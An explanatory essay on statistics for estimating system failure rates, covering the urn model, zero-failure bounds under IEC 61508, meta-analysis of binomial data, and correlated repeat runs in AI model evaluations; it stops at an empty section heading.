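# Combining failure rates from large and small samples when the system has changed

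## What does an observed failure rate say about the true one?

A system's true failure rate, p, is the probability that it fails on a single use. People can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by using the system many times. Each use is a trial that ends in success or failure, and the observed rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials.

A failure rate is harder to estimate when the system changes. After a vendor ships an update, most of the trials on record belong to a version that nobody runs any more. To estimate how often the current version fails, we have to decide how much weight to give the observed rate from a large old sample of N trials and how much to give the rate from a small new sample of n trials. That decision rests on an older, simpler theory about what we can infer from a single observed rate when the system stays the same.

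### The urn model

The theory starts from an urn of balls, an example Jacob Bernoulli used in *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, after his death. Suppose the urn holds 990 white balls and 10 black ones. For each draw, someone stirs the balls, takes one without looking, notes its colour and puts it back. White means success and black means failure, so the true failure rate p is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, on every draw.

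Putting the ball back after each draw keeps the chance of a failure the same every time, so earlier draws have no influence on later ones. If a black ball came out and stayed out, 9 black balls would remain among 999, and the chance of a failure on the next draw would fall from 1% to 0.9%. Statisticians call a sequence of draws with replacement a Bernoulli process. Bernoulli proved that over a long run the share of black balls among the draws very probably comes close to the share in the urn, which is the simplest case of the law of large numbers.

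*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2017) shows how the urn model can apply to a computer program, even though a program does the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same circumstances. Each time the program runs, we add a ball to the urn, white if the output matched the specification and black if it did not. We write a serial number and the input on each ball. After a long time, the urn holds the program's whole operational history, and drawing a ball at random picks one of its past runs at random.

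If the urn holds S balls and D(j) of them carry input j, then input j comes up with probability D(j)/S. The failure rate p is the sum of these probabilities over all the inputs on which the program fails, which are the numbers on the red balls. Suppose a payroll program fails only on surnames with an apostrophe. If 100 balls in an urn of 10,000 carry such a name, p is 1%. If the program is moved to an office in Dublin where such names are five times as common, p becomes 5% although the code is unchanged. The randomness is all in which inputs arrive, so the program itself can be deterministic. Ladkin thinks that programs with a random step could fit the model too, with the same number appearing on balls of both colours, but he warns that the bookkeeping grows very quickly as random steps are added.

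### What the model requires

An observed rate is a fair estimate of p only if the trials resemble draws from such an urn. Ladkin's chapter gives most of the conditions, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give a fuller set for engineers who assess safety systems:

- The failure rate stays constant from trial to trial, which an update to the system can easily prevent.
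- Every trial begins in the same state. A program that keeps something in memory between runs may fail on its tenth run because of its third.
- The outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. Correlated trials carry less information than their number suggests.
- Each kind of input turns up as often in the trials as in real use. This frequency is the input distribution; reliability engineers call it the operational profile.
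- Whoever keeps the count notices every failure and records no false ones.

Ladkin illustrates the need for accurate recording with a blind recorder who guesses the colour of each ball drawn from an urn. Even if every ball is white, this recorder reports about half the draws as failures, and drawing more balls does not correct the error. Much smaller recording errors also matter when failures are rare. If p is 1% and the recorder wrongly marks 1 success in 100 as a failure, the observed rate settles near 2%, however large the sample.

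Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the one on record, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and while it is on, the software stops doing its normal job. The vendor's records contain no such inputs. A customer whose plant occasionally produces the combination will see failures that nothing in the records indicated, even though the two streams of inputs match everywhere else.

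For many purposes that is stricter than necessary. If a share d of the inputs differs between the trials and real use, the failure rate can differ by at most d. A mismatch of one input in a thousand hardly matters for a claimed failure rate of 5%, but it can invalidate a claim of one in ten thousand, which is the size of claim Ladkin and Littlewood have in mind.

### How far chance moves the observed rate

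Even when every condition holds, luck separates the observed rate from p. The standard error measures the typical distance between them. For a sample of n trials it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and for the large sample N takes the place of n. Take a true rate of 1%. With 20 trials the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/20), about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. With 2,000 trials it is 0.22 percentage points. A hundred times as many trials buy ten times the precision.

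When the true failure rate p is 1%, the observed rate from 20 trials has a standard error of 2.2 points, which suggests that so few trials reveal little about p. They cannot produce an observed rate of 1%, since the possible results are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. Of such samples, 81.8% contain no failures, 16.5% contain one, and 1.7% contain two or more. A tester who runs 20 trials will therefore usually report no failures, and will otherwise report a rate at least five times the true one.

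A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true p about 95 times in 100 if the experiment were repeated many times. For large samples, the usual interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate because p is unknown. Twenty failures in 2,000 trials give an interval from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. This method is unsuitable for one failure in 20 trials, where it gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of failures, produces an interval from 0.1% to 25%.

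The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that p lies in the particular range someone has computed, though people often read it that way. In *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) similarly notes that a statistical result about software gives a degree of confidence in a failure rate, rather than establishing that the software fails at that rate.

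### When no trial has failed

Safety engineers mostly work with samples that contain no failures. Putting an observed rate of zero into the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that 20 clean trials had proved the system perfect. A tester can instead calculate how probable a clean record would be for a given p. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. If p were 3/n, that probability would be about e⁻³, or 5%, and a higher p would make it lower still. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

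To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. The multipliers are −ln 0.05 and −ln 0.01, rounded. For example, claiming a rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. At the same confidence, 20 such trials are enough to claim a rate below 15% (13.9% by the exact formula), and 2,000 are enough to claim a rate below 0.15%.

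The rule has a place in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Annex D of its seventh part offers guidance on judging software by its record. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), a reprint of that part's first edition, attaches familiar conditions: test inputs that follow the distribution of real demands, independent runs, an adequate way of detecting failures, more than 100 test cases and no failure among them. The counts depend on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. For systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, they are:

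| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

These counts are for the strict end of each band. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free demands, while 3,000 would be enough to show a rate below the upper limit of SIL 3. Ladkin and Littlewood list the counts for the upper limits, so their figures for the same grade are a tenth of the standard's. For systems that run continuously, the counts are in hours instead of demands. The top grade takes 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years of operation, which can be divided among all the copies in service.

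The table covers only records with no failures, but a record with failures still gives a bound on the true rate. By the same reasoning, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. This holds as long as nobody repairs the fault while the record is being collected, because a repair creates a new version.

The annex also uses an urn to support a more ambitious claim, that testing has covered everything. Each ball now stands for one property of the program, and the test is complete once every ball has come up. In the worked example, a program has 4,000 properties and 75,000 usable runs, and the probability that testing has missed some property is about 3 in 100,000. This figure assumes that every property is equally likely to come up, which is seldom true with real inputs. A property that comes up once in a million runs has a 93% chance of being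 missed in all 75,000.

The annex is being revised. Genorma's catalogue entry for the third edition, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex, and a voting deadline of 13 November 2026.

### Priors as imagined trials

Twenty clean trials support no better claim than "below 15%" if they are all anyone knows. Usually people know more, and a prior is a way of bringing that knowledge in. It is a probability distribution for p that a person holds before counting the new trials. The most convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like a record of a failures and b successes in earlier trials that nobody actually ran. After k failures in n real trials, the updated distribution is again a Beta, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

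(a + k)/(a + b + n).

Updating therefore means adding real counts to imagined ones. With a = 1 and b = 99, the prior is equivalent to 100 imagined trials with one failure, and its mean is 1%. An observed failure rate of 5% moves the estimate to only 2/120, or 1.7%, if it comes from one failure in 20 trials, but to 101/2,100, or 4.8%, if it comes from 100 failures in 2,000 trials. The prior dominates when the sample is small, so a careless choice of prior does the most harm in the cases where people most need one.

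A prior also lets us give a probability that p is below some value, which a confidence interval does not. Suppose someone regards all values of p as equally likely at the start, which is the Beta distribution with a = b = 1. After 20 trials without a failure, this person can say that p is below 13.3% with probability 95%. The corresponding confidence bound was 13.9%, which is close but has a different meaning. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which, taken literally, requires a prior.

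We observe successes and failures, not the failure rate p itself, but Bruno de Finetti showed how little a person has to assume to use a fixed but unknown p. Trials are exchangeable for someone if their order carries no information for that person, so that a failure in third place counts the same as one in thirtieth place. If the sequence of trials could go on forever, anyone who judges it exchangeable must reason as though each trial had the same failure rate p, independently of the others, with a prior describing the uncertainty about p.

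Exchangeable trials need not be independent for the person watching them. Suppose a machine is equally likely to come from either of two factories, one whose machines fail 1% of the time and one whose machines fail 10% of the time. The chance that the first trial fails is 5.5%. If it does fail, the observer learns that the machine is more likely to have come from the worse factory, so the chance of a failure on the second trial rises to 9.2%, even though the machine has not changed. Learning about future trials from past ones in this way depends on the judgement that their order is irrelevant. An update in the middle of the sequence is a good reason to withdraw that judgement.

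### Does software fit the model at all?

Some engineers reject the whole approach for software, and the standards differ on it. IEC 61508 allows such calculations, but DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates because its committee found no method whose results deserved confidence. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) side with DO-178C. They accept that a run ends in success or failure but deny that its chance of success is the same every time.

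One of their examples is a program with a 16-bit counter that goes up by one at each run. The program works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. Another is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. They add that a hidden feature may stay inactive for years until somebody presses the right keys, and that running a million copies for one hour each does not show how one copy behaves in its second hour. They allow that the model might suit a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

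Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that in these examples people broke the model's conditions. A trial needs a defined starting state, a triggering input and an outcome. A run that starts with the counter at its maximum is a different kind of trial from one that starts with it at zero, which is why programmers of safety systems reset the memory before each run. In the leap-year case the date is an input, and every recorded date is in the past, so future runs share no inputs with the recorded ones. Hidden features cause trouble only if their triggers do not arrive at random. If the triggers are random, the resulting failures count like any others.

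The zero-failure rule gives true bounds in both main examples. After 65,535 clean runs, it supports a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, and a program that fails once per turn of the counter has a long-run rate of 1 in 65,536. After 1,460 clean days, it supports a rate below 1 day in 487, and the leap-year program fails on 1 day in 1,461. These bounds don't justify believing that the program is correct or that the next run will go well, which is the belief Daniels and Tudor attack. The bounds also hold partly by luck. If the wrapped counter had left the program hanging, a possibility Daniels and Tudor raise, every later run would have failed too and the bound would have been worthless.

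Ladkin answers the point about duration by saying that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are practically the same process. That is right if the program restarts from the same state before each trial. If it keeps running and carries state from one trial to the next, Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument, and the urn model does not apply under Ladkin's own conditions.

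It is harder to say how often the conditions hold in practice, and the defenders concede a good deal on this point. Ladkin agrees that nobody should simply apply a number from the IEC table to a program. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, who wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. One trial would have to run from start-up to shut-down, with everything the system received in between counted as a single input. Such inputs almost never repeat, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that future use will match the record. They also describe software whose developers were sure that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

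Memory between runs can sometimes be handled by splitting the program or redefining its input. A controller that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood split it into a part that computes the rise and a part that responds to the result, and the second part keeps no memory. If a program resets itself at fixed points, everything it receives between two resets can count as one long input.

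The model fits best where demands are rare and the system starts afresh each time. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) give the example of systems that shut down nuclear reactors, which may go a year between demands. The software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor that no feasible amount of testing can establish the rates of one in a billion mentioned in aviation rules. They also note that Daniels and Tudor defend DO-178C by citing its nearly 30 years of good service, which is also a statistical argument, though it is made without numbers.

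This dispute had appeared earlier in the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, where one participant flatly denied that running software is a random process. A defender of the model wrote that "there is no advocacy here" and that the model is plausible for some systems, though nobody claims that all systems must behave that way. On that reading, the two sides disagree mainly about how many real programs fit the model. The urn model can apply even though software is deterministic, because only the inputs need to arrive at random, but this does not show that a given set of records meets the model's conditions.

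Daniels and Tudor conclude that a reliability claim covers only the version that people tested, so data collection must start again for a new version unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Ladkin describes a colleague's company that regularly faces this problem. It makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The software is older than IEC 61508:2010, and a literal reading of the standard requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The rewritten program might do just as well, or it might have a bug or two, and it would have no operating record when released.

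## How should two rates be combined when nothing has changed?

A system has failed 20 times in 2,000 trials, an observed rate of 1%. A colleague then runs the same version another 20 times, on inputs that arrive as they did before, and sees one failure, an observed rate of 5%. In the urn model, two people have drawn from the same urn, so it makes no difference who drew which ball. The best estimate of the failure rate p comes from pooling the results, which means dividing total failures by total trials. That gives 21 failures in 2,020 trials, or 1.04%.

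### Why adding the counts works best

Let x be the observed rate in the large sample and y the observed rate in the small one. Any weighted average wx + (1 − w)y is right on average, because both samples have the same true rate. The weights only affect how far chance moves the result. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is p(1 − p)/N for the large sample and p(1 − p)/n for the small one. The samples are independent, so the variance of the weighted average is

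p(1 − p) × [w²/N + (1 − w)²/n].

We minimize this variance by setting its derivative with respect to w to zero. This gives w/N = (1 − w)/n, so w = N/(N + n), and each sample's weight is its share of the trials. The weighted average becomes (Nx + ny)/(N + n), which is the pooled rate, since Nx and ny are the numbers of failures in the two samples. Its variance is p(1 − p)/(N + n), the same as for a single sample of N + n trials.

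In the example, the large sample gets 99% of the weight and the small one gets 1%, so the small sample's 5% failure rate moves the estimate only from 1% to 1.04%.

A Beta prior gives almost the same answer. If we start with one imagined failure and one imagined success, we have 21 failures and 1,981 successes after the large sample, then 22 and 2,000 after the small one. The mean is 22/2,022, or 1.09%, slightly above 1.04% because of the two imagined trials. There is a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.7% and 1.6%. Taking the small sample first, or both at once, gives the same distribution.

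### Averaging the percentages

Averaging 1% and 5% to get 3% is unbiased but much noisier than pooling the trials, because it gives each of the colleague's 20 trials a hundred times as much weight as each of the other 2,000. If p is 1%, the pooled rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, while the plain average has one of 1.12 points, about five times as large.

The plain average is as precise as a pooled sample of 4Nn/(N + n) trials, which here is 79. This number never exceeds 4n, or 80, however large N becomes. When the large sample is more than three times the size of the small one, the plain average is less precise than the large sample's rate alone. People easily make the mistake of averaging the rates when a report gives monthly failure rates without the number of trials.

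### A sample with no failures

Medical statisticians often combine rates from many studies in a meta-analysis. They usually weight each study by one over its variance. With the true variances, this is the same as pooling, because p(1 − p) appears in every weight and cancels. But nobody knows p, so analysts use each study's observed rate instead. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, call it a fundamental flaw to treat these estimated variances as known.

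The flaw has little effect in our example. The small sample's estimated variance is 0.05 × 0.95/20, so its weight falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the combined estimate is 1.01%. Now suppose the colleague's 20 trials had all succeeded, as most samples of 20 do when p is 1%. Their estimated variance would be zero and their weight infinite, so the combined estimate would be 0%, despite the 20 failures in the other 2,000 trials. Pooling would give 20/2,020, or 0.99%.

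Dividing by zero is undefined, so analysts either drop a sample with no failures or alter its counts. Dropping it is a serious error when failures are rare. If many testers each run a system 20 times, the system fails 1% of the time, and an analyst keeps only the samples with at least one failure, the remaining rates average 5.5%. The habit is common in the related problem of comparing two treatments. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature*, a paper on sparse medical data, criticises researchers for routinely discarding trials with no events in either group.

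Altering the counts usually means adding half a failure and half a success, so that 0 in 20 becomes 0.5 in 21, or 2.4%. Analysts make this correction because they often work with the logarithm of the odds, which is undefined for a rate of zero. Lin and Xu (2020) warn in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* that the correction can shift the result considerably when events are rare. Suppose we have our 20 failures in 2,000 trials, plus 100 samples of 20 trials each with no failures. The pooled rate is 20/4,000, or 0.5%. The log-odds method with the half-failure correction gives 1.9%, so adding 2,000 trials without a failure almost doubles the original estimate of 1%.

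Another family of methods transforms each rate with the arcsine function, which makes the variance depend only on the number of trials and so removes the trouble with zeros. With the most popular version, the Freeman–Tukey double arcsine, the analyst must supply a single "overall" sample size to turn the combined figure back into a percentage, and there is no clear rule for choosing it. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation* describes a set of hepatitis C studies with between 29 and more than 200,000 people. Using the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which was 85, gave a combined rate below the rate in every study. The arithmetic and geometric means gave 1.96 and 1.59 infections per 1,000, with no good reason to prefer either. Combining a large old sample with a small new one involves the same kind of imbalance in sample size.

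Lin and Xu, like Nyaga and Arbyn, recommend working with the raw counts. The analyst assumes that the failures in each sample follow a binomial distribution and fits the rate directly to the counts, so a sample with no failures needs no special treatment. Generalised linear mixed models also let the true rate vary between samples. If it does not vary, they reduce to pooling. Lin and Xu add that fitting these models can fail with fewer than about ten studies or events, but pooling two samples only requires adding their counts.

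*Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a medical review, uses this method to study lasting heart weakness in children after an inflammatory illness linked to COVID-19. Seven of its ten patient groups had no cases. The reviewers had planned to use log-odds but made a binomial model of the raw counts their main analysis. They kept the log-odds method as a check, with corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, to see how much the result depended on the correction.

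The same difficulty arises with failures per hour, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Meta-analysis of incidence rate data in the presence of zero events* (Spittal, Pirkis and Gurrin, 2015) compared the usual weighting with Poisson regression, which uses the counts and the time observed. For two samples with one common rate, Poisson regression estimates that rate as total failures divided by total hours.

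### Two thousand trials of twenty prompts

Pooling by trial count assumes that every trial adds the same amount of new information. Tests of AI language models often break this assumption because testers run each prompt (the text given to the model as input) many times. The models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. But some prompts are harder than others, so a prompt that has failed once is more likely than the rest to fail on another run.

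Suppose a tester runs each of g prompts m times, so that N = gm. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, and assume that different prompts are independent. A single trial has variance p(1 − p). The total number of failures on one prompt has m of these variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of runs. Its variance is therefore

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

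Adding this up over g prompts and dividing by N² gives the variance of the observed rate:

(p(1 − p)/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people in each household or village. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. The effective sample size is N when ρ is 0 and falls to g, the number of prompts, when ρ is 1, because every repeat of a prompt then gives the same result.

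With 20 prompts run 100 times each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The 2,000 trials therefore carry as much information as about 65 independent ones, and at p = 1% the standard error is 1.2 points rather than 0.22. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed g/ρ = 20/0.3, or about 67. Running 2,000 different prompts once each would take the same number of runs and give an effective size of 2,000.

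The danger is greatest when failures are rare. A rate of 1% with ρ = 0.3 could arise if about 1 prompt in 31 fails 31% of the time and the others never fail. A tester who picks 20 prompts at random has a 52% chance of picking none that can fail. If that happens, all 2,000 trials would pass, and the zero-failure rule would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.15%, even though the system fails on 1% of its real inputs.

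Correlation also changes how much weight each sample should get. If the large sample has 65 effective trials and the colleague tried 20 new prompts once each, the best weights are 65 to 20. The small sample's share of the weight rises from 1% to 23%, and the combined estimate becomes 1.9%. If the colleague instead ran the same 20 prompts once more, each prompt now has 101 runs instead of 100, so plain pooling is right and the effective size stays at about 65.

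Trials can be correlated even when no prompt is repeated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons this happens in conventional software: inputs may move into a region where the program fails and stay there, or a first failure may corrupt the program's memory and make the next one more likely. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose the overall failure rate p is 1%, but the chance rises to 50% straight after a failure. The correlation between neighbouring runs is then r = 0.49, and it shrinks as runs get further apart. Over a long record the design effect is (1 + r)/(1 − r), or about 3, so 2,000 trials are worth about 680 independent ones.

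Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who doubts independence should sometimes have less confidence after a clean record than after one with some failures. This is because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters, which a clean record does not provide.

### How strong the correlation is

The value of 0.3 is realistic for at least some AI tests. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran questions from two standard sets of test questions up to 64 times each. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and other tools, the correlation between runs of one question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

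The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where it answered 6.6% correctly. Its 1,664 runs gave about as much information as 83 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, which would be 0.6 points here. With the correlation they measured, it should be 2.7 points. Elsewhere, they correctly split the variance into a part that shrinks only with more questions and a part that also shrinks with more repeats, and conclude from this that a tester with a fixed budget should spread it over as many questions as possible.

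Results on different prompts can also be correlated if the prompts come from a common source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a small model's score varied between random selections of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

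The design effect predicted these increases only roughly. On GSM-Symbolic it understated the ratio of the standard deviations by 13% to 21%. The formula assumes an unlimited number of sources, but Qiu's comparison sample included a large share of the available templates and so varied less than the formula predicts. When he corrected for the limited number of templates, the predicted ratio for ten templates was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52.

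The simple formula worked better for reporting a range of uncertainty. Ordinary 95% intervals from ten templates contained the right score only about half the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect raised this to between 93% and 98% on the samples drawn from fewer templates. Qiu took ρ from separate data, which matters because a sample from two or three sources contains too little information to estimate it. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the increase for a typical new one.

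These figures don't establish ρ for rare failures, because they come from tests in which models often got answers wrong, and ρ depends on the model and the set of prompts. A tester with a 1% failure rate has to measure ρ or try several values.

### What AI evaluators recommend

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual starting point for statistics on AI tests. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions, and asks evaluators to report a standard error with every score. When each question is run several times, Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, then computing the standard error from those averages. This accounts for the correlation between repeats without having to estimate ρ. Miller warns against computing the standard error as if every answer were an independent draw.

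For questions that come in groups, he recommends clustered standard errors. These start from the ordinary variance and add a term for each pair of questions in the same group, which is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors differed by 10%.

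Running each question more than once reduces the part of the variance that comes from the model's own randomness. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, Miller shows that two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, while no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If the answer is a single word, evaluators can sometimes read the model's probability of giving it and skip the repeats. To reduce randomness, Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most likely next word. A model with a different temperature may have a different failure rate, so we treat it as a different version.

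Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this approach for tests with thousands of questions, but not for tests with a few hundred or fewer. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the standard interval has zero width, which is the same zero-variance problem that occurs in meta-analysis.

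Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula available in common software) or a Beta distribution that adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the data. For one failure in 20 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6% and the Beta interval is 1.2% to 23.8%. Both are slightly narrower than the exact binomial interval of 0.1% to 25%, which they consider wider than necessary.

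Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations somewhat favour the Beta method, because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. This prior is a poor summary of what people know about a system that rarely fails. After one failure in 20 trials, it gives a mean of 9.1%, compared with the observed rate of 5%. However, they also tested cases where the prior was wrong, and the method still generally did no worse than the standard interval.

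For grouped questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval was reliable in small samples. The method that worked gave each group its own success rate, drawn from a common Beta distribution. Our 2,000 trials use only 20 prompts, so they count as a small sample when choosing a method, however many times we repeat each prompt.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the benchmark as fixed and gives each prompt its own success rate, with a Beta distribution updated after every run. Repeats are then fully informative, because the only uncertainty is how the model behaves on these prompts. That is reasonable if the prompts cover everything the system will have to do. If they are a sample from a wider range of inputs, the resulting intervals leave out the variation that the design effect measures.

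The approach estimates how reliably a model succeeds on each question, which an overall rate doesn't show. In the paper's current version, which adds tests on newer models to the November 2025 original, a small GPT-5.4 model passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in one run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was only 6. On MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models, one model won on 41 of 80 prompts in a single run but had more than a 75% chance of winning on only 23. The other model had more than a 75% chance of winning on about 20.

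These contrasts arise partly because the figures measure different things. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will often pass a single run without meeting a 90% standard. The overall GAIA rates were closer, at 63% for the single run and 54% for the repeated runs. Kher and colleagues also describe the single run as greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so some of the gap may come from the change in decoding setting.

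Their method can also save runs. After each result, the tester chooses the prompt whose next run should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts meet the standard. On GAIA and a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order, and on MT-Bench it took fewer than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, there was no real gain when the standard was a 95% refusal rate, but the method took 54% to 84% fewer runs when the standard was 80% or lower.

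A tester who chooses prompts in this way can't estimate the failure rate by dividing total failures by total trials. Suppose half the prompts never fail, half fail 10% of the time, and all are equally common in real use. The true rate is 5%, but if 90% of the runs go to the prompts that fail, the pooled rate will be about 9%. The tester has to estimate a rate for each prompt and average those rates, weighting each by how often the prompt occurs in real use.

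## When can the small sample be left out?

We assume for now that both samples come from one urn. Adding the small sample then never makes the estimate less precise on average. People consider leaving it out because using it often takes work, such as tracking down the records or checking them for false alarms. To judge whether that work is worthwhile, we need to know how much less precise the estimate would be without the small sample.

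### What the estimate loses

Without the small sample, the estimate is x, the observed rate in the large one. With it, the estimate is (Nx + ny)/(N + n). The difference is

n/(N + n) × (y − x),

which is the small sample's share of the trials times the gap between the observed rates. With 20 failures in 2,000 trials and one in 20, the share is about 1% and the gap is 4 percentage points, so leaving out the small sample shifts the estimate by 0.04 points. The standard error is 0.22 points, more than five times as large.

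Leaving out the small sample also makes the estimate less precise. The variance rises from p(1 − p)/(N + n) to p(1 − p)/N, a factor of 1 + n/N. Here that factor is 1.01, so the standard error grows by half a percent.

We can predict the typical size of the shift before looking at the small sample, but not its exact value. The gap y − x has variance p(1 − p)(1/N + 1/n). Multiplying this by the square of n/(N + n) gives the variance of the shift, which is n/N times the variance of the pooled rate. The typical shift is therefore √(n/N) times the standard error of the pooled rate.

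| Small sample relative to large (n/N) | Increase in standard error | Typical shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 12% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 41% | 1.00 |

Whether these losses matter depends on the decision. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. Twenty failures in 2,000 trials give an upper bound of 1.45%. About ten of the colleague's 20 trials would have to fail to push the pooled bound above 2%, which practically never happens if p is near 1%, so the buyer can do without the extra trials.

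Now suppose the large sample had no failures and the buyer wants a rate below 0.2%. The zero-failure rule gives a bound of 0.15%, which meets the requirement. One failure in the other 20 trials would shift the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points, about as much as before, but it would raise the pooled bound to 0.23% and change the buyer's decision.

A tester can therefore leave out the small sample only if no result it is at all likely to contain would change the decision. The tester should apply this rule before looking at the small sample, because choosing whether to include it after seeing its results introduces a bias.

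Medical reviewers face a similar choice when they decide how hard to search for small studies. Turner, Bird and Higgins (2013), in *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses*, recalculated 1,107 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews without the small studies, those with less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in risk. On the assumption that all studies of a treatment share one true effect, the median estimate was 0.96 times the original and the standard error rose by a median of 11%. By the formula above, an 11% rise means that the omitted studies held about 23% as much information as the rest. But in at least 5% of the meta-analyses the estimated effect changed direction, which happens easily when an effect is close to zero.

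They conclude that a reviewer with a tight deadline may stop searching after finding several large, good studies, but they think it is inappropriate to leave out small studies when the purpose is to resolve a scientific uncertainty. In 70% of the 14,886 meta-analyses they started with, every study was small by their standard, so there was no large study to use instead.

### When a few trials are worth more than their number

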